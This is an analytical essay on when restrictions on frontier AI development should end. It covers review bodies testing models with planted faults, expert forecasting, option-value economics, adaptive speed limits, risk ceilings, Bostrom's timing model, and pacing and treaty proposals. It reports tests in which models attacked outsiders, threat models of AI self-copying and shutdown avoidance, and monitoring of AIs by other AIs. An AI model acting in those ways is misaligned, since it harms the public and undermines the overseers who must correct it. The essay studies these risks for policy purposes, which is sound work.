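A review body would have to catch about 60 faulty models in a row to show with 95% confidence that its false-pass rate is below 5%. It would need to catch about 540 to show that the rate is below the one in 180 that would persuade the sceptic. Testing that many models looks feasible if AI systems do the investigating, but not if teams of human experts do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already use an automated version of the exercise, in which AI agents with the researchers' translation tool did better than agents without it. The review body could also measure false alarms by including models with no planted fault.

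Planted faults might be easier to find than natural ones. In the 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained the model on invented documents, which left clearer traces than a fault that emerged gradually from ordinary training would. A 5% false-pass rate on planted faults should therefore count as a best case, though it would still be much better than having no figure.

Reviewers could also ask developers to predict test results beforehand. Correctly predicting a surprising result is better evidence of understanding than explaining a good result afterwards, because the prediction had a real risk of being wrong. Developers can nearly always find an explanation for a good result once they know it.

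Anthropic has done something like this on a small scale. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic named the test it would use, set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and put its confidence at "moderate". It reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it reached the goal on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Publishing the goal and the test before the result was good practice, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome itself. The result also showed only that Anthropic had become better at attacking its safeguards, which does not establish that they were sufficient.

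A more demanding version would address the gap between weaker and stronger models by having a developer predict, before training its next model, how often that model will attack outsiders in scenarios the reviewers have not yet written. If the developer predicted this correctly for several generations, including some in which capabilities jumped, reviewers would have good reason to think it understood what it was doing. Correct predictions of failure would also count, because a developer that can say in advance which training method will produce a dangerous model has learned something about how to avoid producing one.

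The strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof. Finke describes a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) in which researchers would use interpretability tools to extract the algorithms a neural network has learned. They would then write safety requirements in a formal language and provide a computer-checkable proof that the extracted program meets them. Such a proof might rule out a harmful output or put a limit on its probability. It would also cover untested situations, because a proof can apply to every possible input.

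Finke acknowledges that many AI developers consider this intractable. The extraction step needs the kind of complete understanding that the Anthropic and DeepMind teams no longer treat as their main aim. The requirements are also hard to specify. A mathematician can state precisely that a program never sends more than a gigabyte a day, but nobody knows how to state precisely that it never helps anyone hurt people. Even a valid proof would be of little use if it proved the wrong requirement.

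Proofs about the ordinary software around a model are much more realistic. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists an article on how language models are making formal verification of software feasible at a much larger scale. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A verified proof that the test network had no route to the outside could have ruled out that error without anyone needing to understand the model. It would not have helped AISI, which had deliberately turned on internet access.

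A government could therefore get near-certainty about a few specific barriers, a measured error rate for some kinds of investigation, and a record of developers' predictions. Together these would make a far better case than many passed tests. Someone would still have to judge whether they show that advanced AI can be safe, and most proposals leave that judgment to experts.

### Whether experts could settle it

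Expert agreement can be useful evidence, but its value also depends on the likelihood ratio. If experts would be about as likely to agree when they are wrong as when they are right, their agreement has little value. Agreement among a hundred researchers who have read the same few papers is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred who formed their opinions independently.

Finke considers a council of AI safety experts whose approval would loosen a cap. In one version, the council would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke writes that the agreement should end if it substantially lowers the risk, but this must be a slip, since the agreement would then end just when it was working. Governments might reject the council's estimate if they were more cautious than the council.

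In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, ran an adversarial collaboration on this question, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

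At the start of two months of careful discussion, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, still more than a 160-fold difference.

The questions they found were also not very decisive. The best one was whether an organisation such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. A review body could answer a question like this one, but even a definite answer would leave nearly all of the disagreement in place.

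The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30% for very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned participants gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive. The sample was tiny and the organisers chose people for their disagreement, so the results don't show what AI experts in general believe, but they do show that even a good discussion may achieve little when people start far apart.

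Forecasters' accuracy so far does little to show which side is right about catastrophe. In 2025 the institute checked the near-term forecasts from a larger tournament it had held in 2022, and found that participants' accuracy was not related to how much long-term danger they expected. Participants had also underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. This record is a good reason to distrust anyone's confidence about the pace of progress.

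A council would probably do better with narrower questions. Finke suggests a list, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, of specific technical problems that experts would agree beforehand are central to safety. It would be easier for them to judge whether a problem had been solved than to estimate the chance of extinction. Finke doesn't claim that any of the conditions he sketches would be sufficient alone, and experts would still have to agree on the list.

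He also recommends surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the most promising ways to deal with them. He expects contradictory answers and no clear majority for now, but thinks views will converge as the dangers become more apparent. They may, though the 2023 participants showed little sign of converging. Until views do converge, whoever appoints the council will largely determine its answer. A panel of the 11 concerned participants and a panel of the 11 sceptics could read the same review in 2029 and, in good faith, give opposite advice.

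## How long to wait

If experts still disagree at the end of a review, the government has to choose between letting development go ahead and waiting for better evidence. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly for roads, oil wells and wild land. Their models are a good way to work out what a delay has to achieve to be worthwhile, though they can't be used to find out how dangerous AI is. The models also have fairly clear implications for whether a restriction should end on a fixed date, hold risk to a fixed level or change as evidence arrives.

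### What a delay has to achieve

Suppose, with invented numbers and units, that a new generation of AI has a 15% chance of being unsafe, and that going ahead with it gains a country 100 if it is safe and loses 400 if it is unsafe. Going ahead now gains 25 on average, so a government that had to choose between now and never would go ahead.

If the government waits a year, the gain falls to 90 but the possible loss stays at 400. After the year, the government goes ahead only if a review finds no problem. The imperfect review in the table is the one from the previous section, which passes 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones.

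| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 | 25 |
| Wait for a perfect review | 0.85 × 90 | 76.5 |
| Wait for the imperfect review | 0.85 × 0.95 × 90 − 0.15 × 0.60 × 400 | 36.7 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then go ahead | 0.85 × 90 − 0.15 × 400 | 16.5 |

With these numbers, waiting is better than going ahead if the review passes fewer than about 79% of unsafe systems, so even a mediocre review makes the wait worthwhile.

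Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a decision open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) developed the idea for choices that nobody can undo. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often replaced uncertain future benefits with their average and then decided at once. Henry proved that this method leads planners to make irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even if they are indifferent to risk.

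In the invented example, the option value is the difference in value between waiting with a review and waiting without one. It is 60 for the perfect review and about 20 for the imperfect one. The delay itself reduces value by 8.5, which is less than either review adds.

OECD guidance lists three conditions that must be present together: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, adds that the information is valuable only if the decision can still change. This counts heavily against a pause that ends automatically. The country gets 16.5, which is worse than with no pause at all, if the cap lapses on its end date whatever the reviewers found. It gets nothing if the cap stays permanently whatever they found, and 36.7 if the decision responds to the review.

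A fixed pause can still be worthwhile if people use the time to make the technology safer. If a year of research cut the chance that the technology is unsafe from 15% to 7.5%, a pause that expired automatically would be worth about 53, even without a review. Much of the argument over fixed dates therefore depends on how much safety research would achieve during the pause.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long to wait. Suppose each further year reduces the gain by another 10. If a second review makes the same errors as the first, it adds no information, and the value of the policy drops from 36.7 to 28.6. If its errors are independent, and the government goes ahead only after two clean results, the value rises to 39.8. A third independent review would lower it to 38. The best wait is therefore one year if the reviews repeat the same errors and two years if their errors are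 independent. A government that wants a longer pause needs new kinds of evidence to justify it.

### Evidence that comes only from going ahead

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, contrasted this with cases in which development itself produces the information. For AI, the equivalent distinction is between learning by waiting, where evidence comes with time at a fixed level of technology, and learning by doing, where evidence comes only from advancing the technology.

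The case for some development is stronger when people can learn only by doing. An oil company, for example, has to drill an exploratory well to find out whether there is oil under the sea floor. But Fisher and Hanemann thought this situation less common than it looks, because the main uncertainty is often the environmental harm, which a research programme can usually study without any drilling. They also stressed the importance of how much development is needed before the information arrives.

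In the invented example, suppose a trial at a tenth of full scale would show for certain whether the technology is safe, and could do a tenth of the damage. The trial would be worth 0.85 × 90 − 0.15 × 40 = 70.5, almost as much as a perfect review. If even a small trial could cause the full loss, perhaps because an escaped model can copy itself, the trial would be worth only 16.5. Small trials are therefore a good way to learn about AI only if a failed trial does limited damage.

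AI research involves both kinds of learning. Under a cap, researchers could keep studying existing models, and people using those models would find faults that nobody had noticed. But GPT-5.5's clean record in the UK AI Security Institute's tests was no warning of how GPT-6 Astra would behave.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble than society is because it bears less of the harm or collects more of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm has learned or how willing it is to gamble.

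Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may scale up in each period. Below the cap, the firm can scale as it chooses and pays no tax. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it were running the technology itself, given what it has learned from scaling and from the passage of time. For example, it might allow training runs up to ten times larger in 2028. After seeing that year's test results and incidents, it could allow another tenfold increase in 2029 or keep the cap where it was.

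The paper's first theorem is that no other policy in the model, including a tax or a fixed cap, guarantees society more in the worst case, across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have. The proof starts with a firm that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. The regulator can then do no better than controlling the technology directly, which puts an upper limit on what any policy can guarantee. The harder step is to show that society does at least as well when the firm knows more. A firm that stays below the cap has some reason to be cautious, such as private bad news or a wish to keep its options open. Since society is less willing to gamble than the firm, it gains from that caution too.

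The second theorem is about whether the regulator would stick to the policy. A government may promise to lift a cap on a certain date and later find that keeping the promise would be reckless. Firms that expect the government to change its policy can also behave in ways that influence the new one. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if there is a finite number of technology levels, only the adaptive speed limit both has the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it, whatever has happened so far.

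A five-year cap that ends automatically is not a speed limit in this sense, because its end date stays the same whatever people learn in the meantime. A standing regime with yearly revisions would be closer if it could be revised in practice, but the vetoes in the MIRI draft would make that hard.

The assumptions are strong. There is only one firm, the regulator wants what society wants, and the firm obeys. The firm is at most as cautious as society and knows at least as much as the regulator. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so another policy might do better on average. In an extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that both results still hold when people can make a bad technology good over time, assuming this gets no easier at larger scale. But they don't calculate where the cap should be for AI, or say who should set it or how to enforce it.

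They think the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter was premature, at least in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal about benefits and dangers. The point about learning is convincing, since most of what researchers know about how models recognise tests or justify bad actions comes from models built after GPT-4. The point about harm is weaker, because a good outcome doesn't show that the decision was right. In the invented example, a government that went ahead at once would be pleased with the result 85% of the time, even though waiting for a mediocre review was the better choice.

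### The time needed to meet a risk ceiling

A government could set a monthly limit on risk, as the AI Futures Project proposes, instead of a date or a cap on scale. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (November 2026), Gan asks whether a government can promise such a limit and also promise that AI won't arrive too late. The paper covers only the danger of an irreversible loss of human control, and its analysis starts when AI can fully automate software engineering.

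Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides this danger into two parts. Operating a model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, because every month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Moving to a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties, and that danger depends on how far capabilities advance, regardless of how long the advance takes. Safety knowledge reduces both:

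danger per month = (danger from operating + danger per step × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to it halves the danger.

Slowing down helps only if the extra time produces safety knowledge, because developers still take the same steps and spend longer operating each model along the way. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, limiting research compute so that development finished a year late would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

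The minimum time needed to meet the ceiling follows from a short calculation:

1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492 a month. Safety knowledge must therefore cut the danger by a factor of about 57, and the natural logarithm of 57 is about 4.05.
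2. With all compute devoted to safety research, the companies could add at most about 0.236 units of knowledge a month. Reaching 4.05 would take at least 17.2 months.
3. Development at full speed takes 18 months, and Gan allows 12 months of delay, so 30 months are available.
4. If safety research were less productive, the 17.2 months would lengthen in proportion. It must therefore be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or about 0.57, times as productive as Gan supposes.

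No policy can keep both promises at a value below 0.57. Even that figure understates what is needed, because it assumes that all the compute goes to safety research throughout, leaving none for building the more capable models. Halving the ceiling would add another 2.9 months and raise the minimum to about 0.67.

If safety research turns out to be less productive than assumed, a pause with a fixed end date still ends on schedule, but with more risk remaining. Under a risk ceiling, the delay instead lasts until risk falls to the same limit. Gan sets the ceiling so that it causes exactly 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity. At half that productivity the delay is 25 months, and at a quarter it is 52. A government that adopts a risk ceiling is therefore accepting a pause of unknown length, even if the law never mentions a pause.

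Monthly risks add up under Gan's ceiling, as they do under the AI Futures Project's limit. Companies that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would run a 77% chance of catastrophe. The total risks in Gan's simulations are much lower because the monthly risk is close to the ceiling only near the end.

### Learn, then replay

Gan also describes a policy that would keep both promises. For the first year, developers put all their compute into safety research and don't build more capable systems. They then follow the development path they would have taken at full speed, exactly one year later.

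The policy works because compute keeps growing during the wait. Gan assumes that it quadruples in a year, so research that would have taken half of all compute at the start takes only an eighth a year later, and the other seven-eighths can go to safety. The policy requires safety research to be at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan supposes. Nobody has shown whether any policy would work if safety research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive.

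At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. At the assumed productivity, it leaves 2%. But customers get no AI services for 30 months, so they lose all the value of those services over the first two years. Over five years, Gan estimates the loss at only 13%, because compute and quality grow so fast that most of the value comes later.

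A cheaper version is available if the government can be sure that safety research is as productive as Gan supposes. Developers would spend 7.5 months on safety alone, then give 21% of compute to research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. This plan loses about half of two-year value but only about 4% of five-year value, and it leaves an 8% risk. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be worth a lot of money, even if it didn't make any model safer.

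Nearly all of these figures depend on one group's judgments, because Gan takes the timings and the risks from the AI Futures Project's example. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan treats the project's proposed oversight as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of later danger to cut the risk from 75% to 40%, as the project supposes. The 0.57 is a fraction of that 8.3%, so a regulator would be trying to show that research reaches 57% of a rate based on the project's guess.

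Others think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites a forecasting group that estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%. If the final model were a fifth as dangerous and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum time would fall from about 17 months to about 10.

Gan also assumes that companies follow the rules, that regulators can measure the danger, and that compute grows at the same rate whatever the policy. The last assumption is doubtful for a company that has to buy chips with no revenue for 30 months. In the main scenario, safety knowledge fully protects every later model, although methods that work on weaker models may fail on stronger ones. If half of the knowledge were lost, learn-then-replay would need research to be more productive than Gan supposes. Finally, Gan assumes that the danger ends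 once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because such a system could help align its successors.

### Why a rival limits the delay

Gan bases the 12-month deadline on a judgment about competition between countries. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads its closest rival by four to eight months, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing. Catching up would take longer than the current lead, presumably because a rival with less compute makes the same progress more slowly. Gan applies the deadline to every level of capability, since a rival could overtake the United States at any of them.

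If the permitted delay were eight months instead of 12, safety research would have to reach at least 0.66 of its assumed productivity, and with four months it would have to reach 0.78. An agreement that made a two-year delay acceptable would lower the minimum to about 0.41. In this model, getting a rival to wait too helps a regulator in much the same way as better safety research would.

The deadline is cruder than a real race. Under it, a delay of 11 months does no strategic harm, and one of 13 months is forbidden. Gan also assumes that the rival never reacts, although a real rival might steal the leader's model, speed up when it saw the leader stop, or decide to stop too. Gan doesn't consider how careful the rival would be, which largely determines how bad it would be to fall behind.

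If a leader pauses alone, the size of its lead limits how long the pause can last, even if its law sets no end date. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls this burning a lead. He finds it relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also thinks it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. If two countries are level, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a set period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

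By these estimates, a five-year cap like Finke's would last several times longer than any country could safely maintain alone, so it makes sense only if the main rivals join. The catch-up estimate would then matter mostly for the exit rules, because it indicates how quickly a country would have to restart if another left.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Barnett rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for very long delays. Bostrom reaches a quite different conclusion when he counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

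His simplest model assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years with it if all goes well. The second figure is roughly how long people would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if (1 − risk that everyone dies) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk up to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

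These figures compare launching now with never launching. If waiting makes the launch safer, people should wait as long as the fall in risk is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best delay is about eight months. The table gives some other results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

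| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits in the table come from high initial risk and fairly slow progress. If progress is fast, the danger soon falls, and if it is very slow, most people alive today would die before it fell much.

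Some of the results depend heavily on how much people discount future years of life. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the advice is to launch immediately. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the advice is to wait 29 years. A government would have to be very sure of its discount rate to rely on either answer.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects a burst of progress once human-level AI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year and 5% for five years after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Both pauses end at points where he assumed progress would slow, so their lengths mostly reflect his guesses about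 the phases. His general advice, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This advice is more robust than the numbers.

In a further version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and a system's chance of passing a test is one minus its risk of causing catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass does little to distinguish them. Even so, having the tests is always better than not having them. In one scenario they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5 years and lower the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises slightly. Like Koh and Sanguanmoo, Bostrom concludes that governments should choose a rule for responding to evidence instead of setting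 a date. He adds that the tests are worth having only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

He also explains how an adjustable pause could become permanent. Each time the launch date arrives, another short delay may look attractive. The people in charge may always be in reasonable health and have good personal reasons to wait, even as others die. Competition would normally prevent this, so he worries most about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. The Swiss parliament's five extensions show that something similar can happen when the stakes are much lower.

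The strongest criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns whose interests it counts. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. On an online forum, one reader objected that the interests of existing people obviously should not be the basis for society's decisions. The reply was that governments usually consider even fewer people, since they care little about those in other countries. That is probably true, but extinction would prevent every future generation from existing, and a model that gives this no weight will justify far more risk than most people would accept. Bostrom set that question aside for later work and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

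Even a model built on a wider view may not support a very long wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching advanced AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Selfish actors who valued their own survival would accept even more risk, so safer methods might simply encourage them to launch sooner.

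### Early or late

Bostrom would pause once human-level AI exists. In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is as early as possible. Gan compared start times for a 12-month pause during which developers move their research compute to safety work. The table shows the chance of catastrophe for each start time. Without a pause, the chance is 75%.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still helps at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk at the best start |
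|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A later pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons also stop being useful. Even then, the gain is three percentage points. Month 0 is when AI fully automates software engineering, so none of this supports a pause that begins before that point.

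The two also disagree about how dangerous the pause itself is. In Bostrom's main models, the danger comes at launch, and holding back a finished system adds no new risk. In Gan's, developers keep operating the latest model during the pause, and by the last weeks before the final milestone that model is so dangerous that a pause would do more harm than good. Who is right probably depends on how well researchers can contain a model while they study it. The tests of July 2026, in which models attacked real people and organisations, are some evidence for Gan's view, although the testers had left internet access on. If containment is unreliable, a government that wants to learn from a very capable model should start the pause before developers reach the most dangerous one.

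## Designs that combine the two

Nobody can know in advance when developers will build the most dangerous model, so a start date for restrictions set years ahead could easily be wrong. Several proposals therefore keep a permanent authority and tie each restriction to a trigger. Others restrict development from the start but adjust the limit as evidence comes in.

### Pauses triggered by a dangerous ability

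Some participants in the 2023 pause debate argued for a conditional pause. Regulators would test new models for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to copy themselves to other computers and keep running there. If a model did too well on these tests, its developer would have to stop improving it until there was good evidence that the danger would not arise.

One suggested trigger was a model that could do 80% of the steps in such a task with 80% reliability. This builds in some margin. In a ten-step task, a model that could do only eight steps would need help to finish. Even a model that could do all ten with 80% reliability would finish only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), assuming independent steps and one attempt at each. The margin is smaller than it looks, though, because a model that could retry failed steps would do much better.

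Supporters of a later pause expected it to have advantages over an immediate one. Safety researchers would have more capable models to study when the pause began. Politicians would have clearer evidence of danger, which might help them keep the pause going longer. A later pause would also be easier to agree on, because developers would not have to give up anything they were already doing.

The main weakness is that the trigger could come too late. Regulators would test a model only after its developer had trained it. Users also keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, so a model that was below the threshold in March might be above it by September without further training. A regulator could order the company to withdraw the model, but that would not remove copies people had already downloaded. Treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that waited for the trigger before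 building institutions would have little to respond with.

The burden of proof shifts to the developer when the pause begins. Until then, a developer can continue unless a test reveals danger, as under the FRONTIER Act. Afterwards, the developer has to show that continuing is safe, as under the MONITOR Act. If the evidence is unclear, the developer can therefore continue before the pause but not once it has begun.

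### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty along these lines. Any model above a compute threshold would need audits during its development. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set the threshold, approve the timing of the tests and examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure the model's development paused. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

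The institutes and audits would be permanent, but a pause would apply to one model at a time. Other developers could keep working, so a pause would create little overhang. The paused company would fall behind its competitors, however, so it would have a strong reason to dispute the finding.

The treaty's default is unclear. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but they require a pause only if the institutes "determine" that it is not. An institute with mixed evidence might be unable to reach either conclusion. The developer would then presumably have to stop under the first wording but could continue under the second.

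They do not describe how a pause would end either. Presumably the developer would change the model and the institutes would test it again. But they cite Britain's institute as acknowledging that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so the institutes might ask for more than good test results, such as a safety case.

Institutes might also disagree. For security reasons, an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, and the others would have to accept its results. The treaty has no procedure for settling a dispute if, for example, the American institute clears an American model and China doubts the result. Since each state would enforce pauses on its own territory, the developer's home government would in practice make the final decision.

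The compute threshold is also undecided. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 10,000. Leaving the number to the institutes makes the treaty easier to draft, but governments would sign it without knowing how many models it covered.

### Pacing

By 2026 many people in the industry preferred the word "pacing" to "pause". More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, published that July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces the next AI systems.

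The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down, so the letter has no trigger, limit or end date. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the frontier companies have also adopted the term and backed the letter. The vagueness probably helped, because people who want to delay superintelligence by ten years and people who want an extra month of testing could both sign it.

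The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, tried to make the idea more precise in a 2026 report. It found some evidence that companies are getting close to automating AI research. For example, the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months. But it found little evidence so far that partial automation had sped up AI progress overall, and the arguments about danger were mostly qualitative.

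IFP therefore suggests an "if-then" rule. Officials would identify in advance which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to serving customers, developing applications, making AI safer or strengthening society's defences. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

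People who disagree about how much automation will speed up AI could still accept such a rule. Someone who doubts that it will speed up AI much should expect that the threshold won't be reached, and so would give up little by agreeing.

But IFP leaves CAISI, the US government's testing body, to set the thresholds, and does not recommend that anyone commit to following them. Crossing one would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources, so officials would still have to decide what to do, possibly in a hurry. IFP considers a scenario in which big jumps in capability come every week or even every day. At that pace, several jumps would happen between the meetings of a monthly committee. IFP also states no condition for ending the response beyond the general aim of making further automation safe.

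### Four options for the United States

A week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project published four ways the US government could pace its own companies. It would start with the simplest and work towards the most difficult, using only one of the middle two.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies would keep their income, and the AI Futures Project thinks the government could do this almost immediately. The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until one of the other options was ready. A company could prepare by having its models generate training data beforehand, and its staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

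A bigger problem is that safety research on the companies' chips would stop too, unless the government found a way to exempt it. In Gan's model, a delay that adds no safety knowledge raises the risk, so this kind of pause should be short.

The second option sets minimum shares of compute. For example, a company might have to use 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving its models. Regulators would find it hard to decide what counts as safety research, so auditors would check that the company had published the code and results from that 25%, with a few exceptions for secrets such as a model's design. A company that used this share to improve its products would have to publish that research where its rivals could read it. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

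Fixed shares restrain companies less as they buy more chips. The project assumes that the published research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, making 10% in all. Suppose a company had previously spent half its compute on improving its models. The rules would cut that to a fifth of its original level, but if the company's total compute quadrupled each year, as Gan assumes, it would return to that level after about 14 months. Officials would therefore have to keep raising the minimums. The project suggests adjusting them based on measurements of what the newest models can do.

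Under the third option, companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. A model completed in January could start helping with research in October. Unlike the other options, this one relaxes by itself as each model gets older. It would slow companies only slightly if AI was improving slowly, but much more if each model was helping to build a far better one. The public could also have months of experience with a model before a company relied on it for research. Auditors enforcing the rule would have to decide whether a piece of work counted as AI research. An exemption for safety research would bring back the problem that the publication rule was meant to avoid.

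The fourth option is the monthly risk ceiling, which outside assessors would enforce. The AI Futures Project considers it the best of the four if the government can run it well. A ceiling would give companies a reason to choose a safer but less efficient type of model, or to withdraw a model that misbehaved, whereas a compute rule slows safe and unsafe work alike. Fixed compute shares also add most of their extra time at fairly low levels of capability, when it is less useful. But a compute share is easier to check than a risk estimate and less open to political pressure.

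The project's members are confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI fully automates software engineering. Their median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start now, but they recommend trying out a small safety share immediately because they worry that developers may have reached more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that this one has passed.

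None of the last three options has an end date. The project hopes that an international agreement will replace them. However, the project would allow American companies to speed up again if China seemed about to overtake the United States, and it would relax the risk ceiling if China accelerated. The limits could therefore loosen without any improvement in safety.

### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A, its international proposal, as a recommendation, in the form of a detailed scenario. The US government makes good decisions throughout, by assumption, while other governments follow their own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describe roughly these stages:

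1. The United States and China declare their chips and temporarily stop all new training. They move the chips to data centres that both can monitor. The project expects them to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and the monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare.
2. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. Companies have to publish their research, but not the parameters of their best models.
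3. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of top human experts. Companies keep these AIs in guarded data centres, where other AIs watch them, and use them for alignment research.
4. Once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. In the scenario this happens around 2040, and the AIs begin developing superintelligence soon afterwards.

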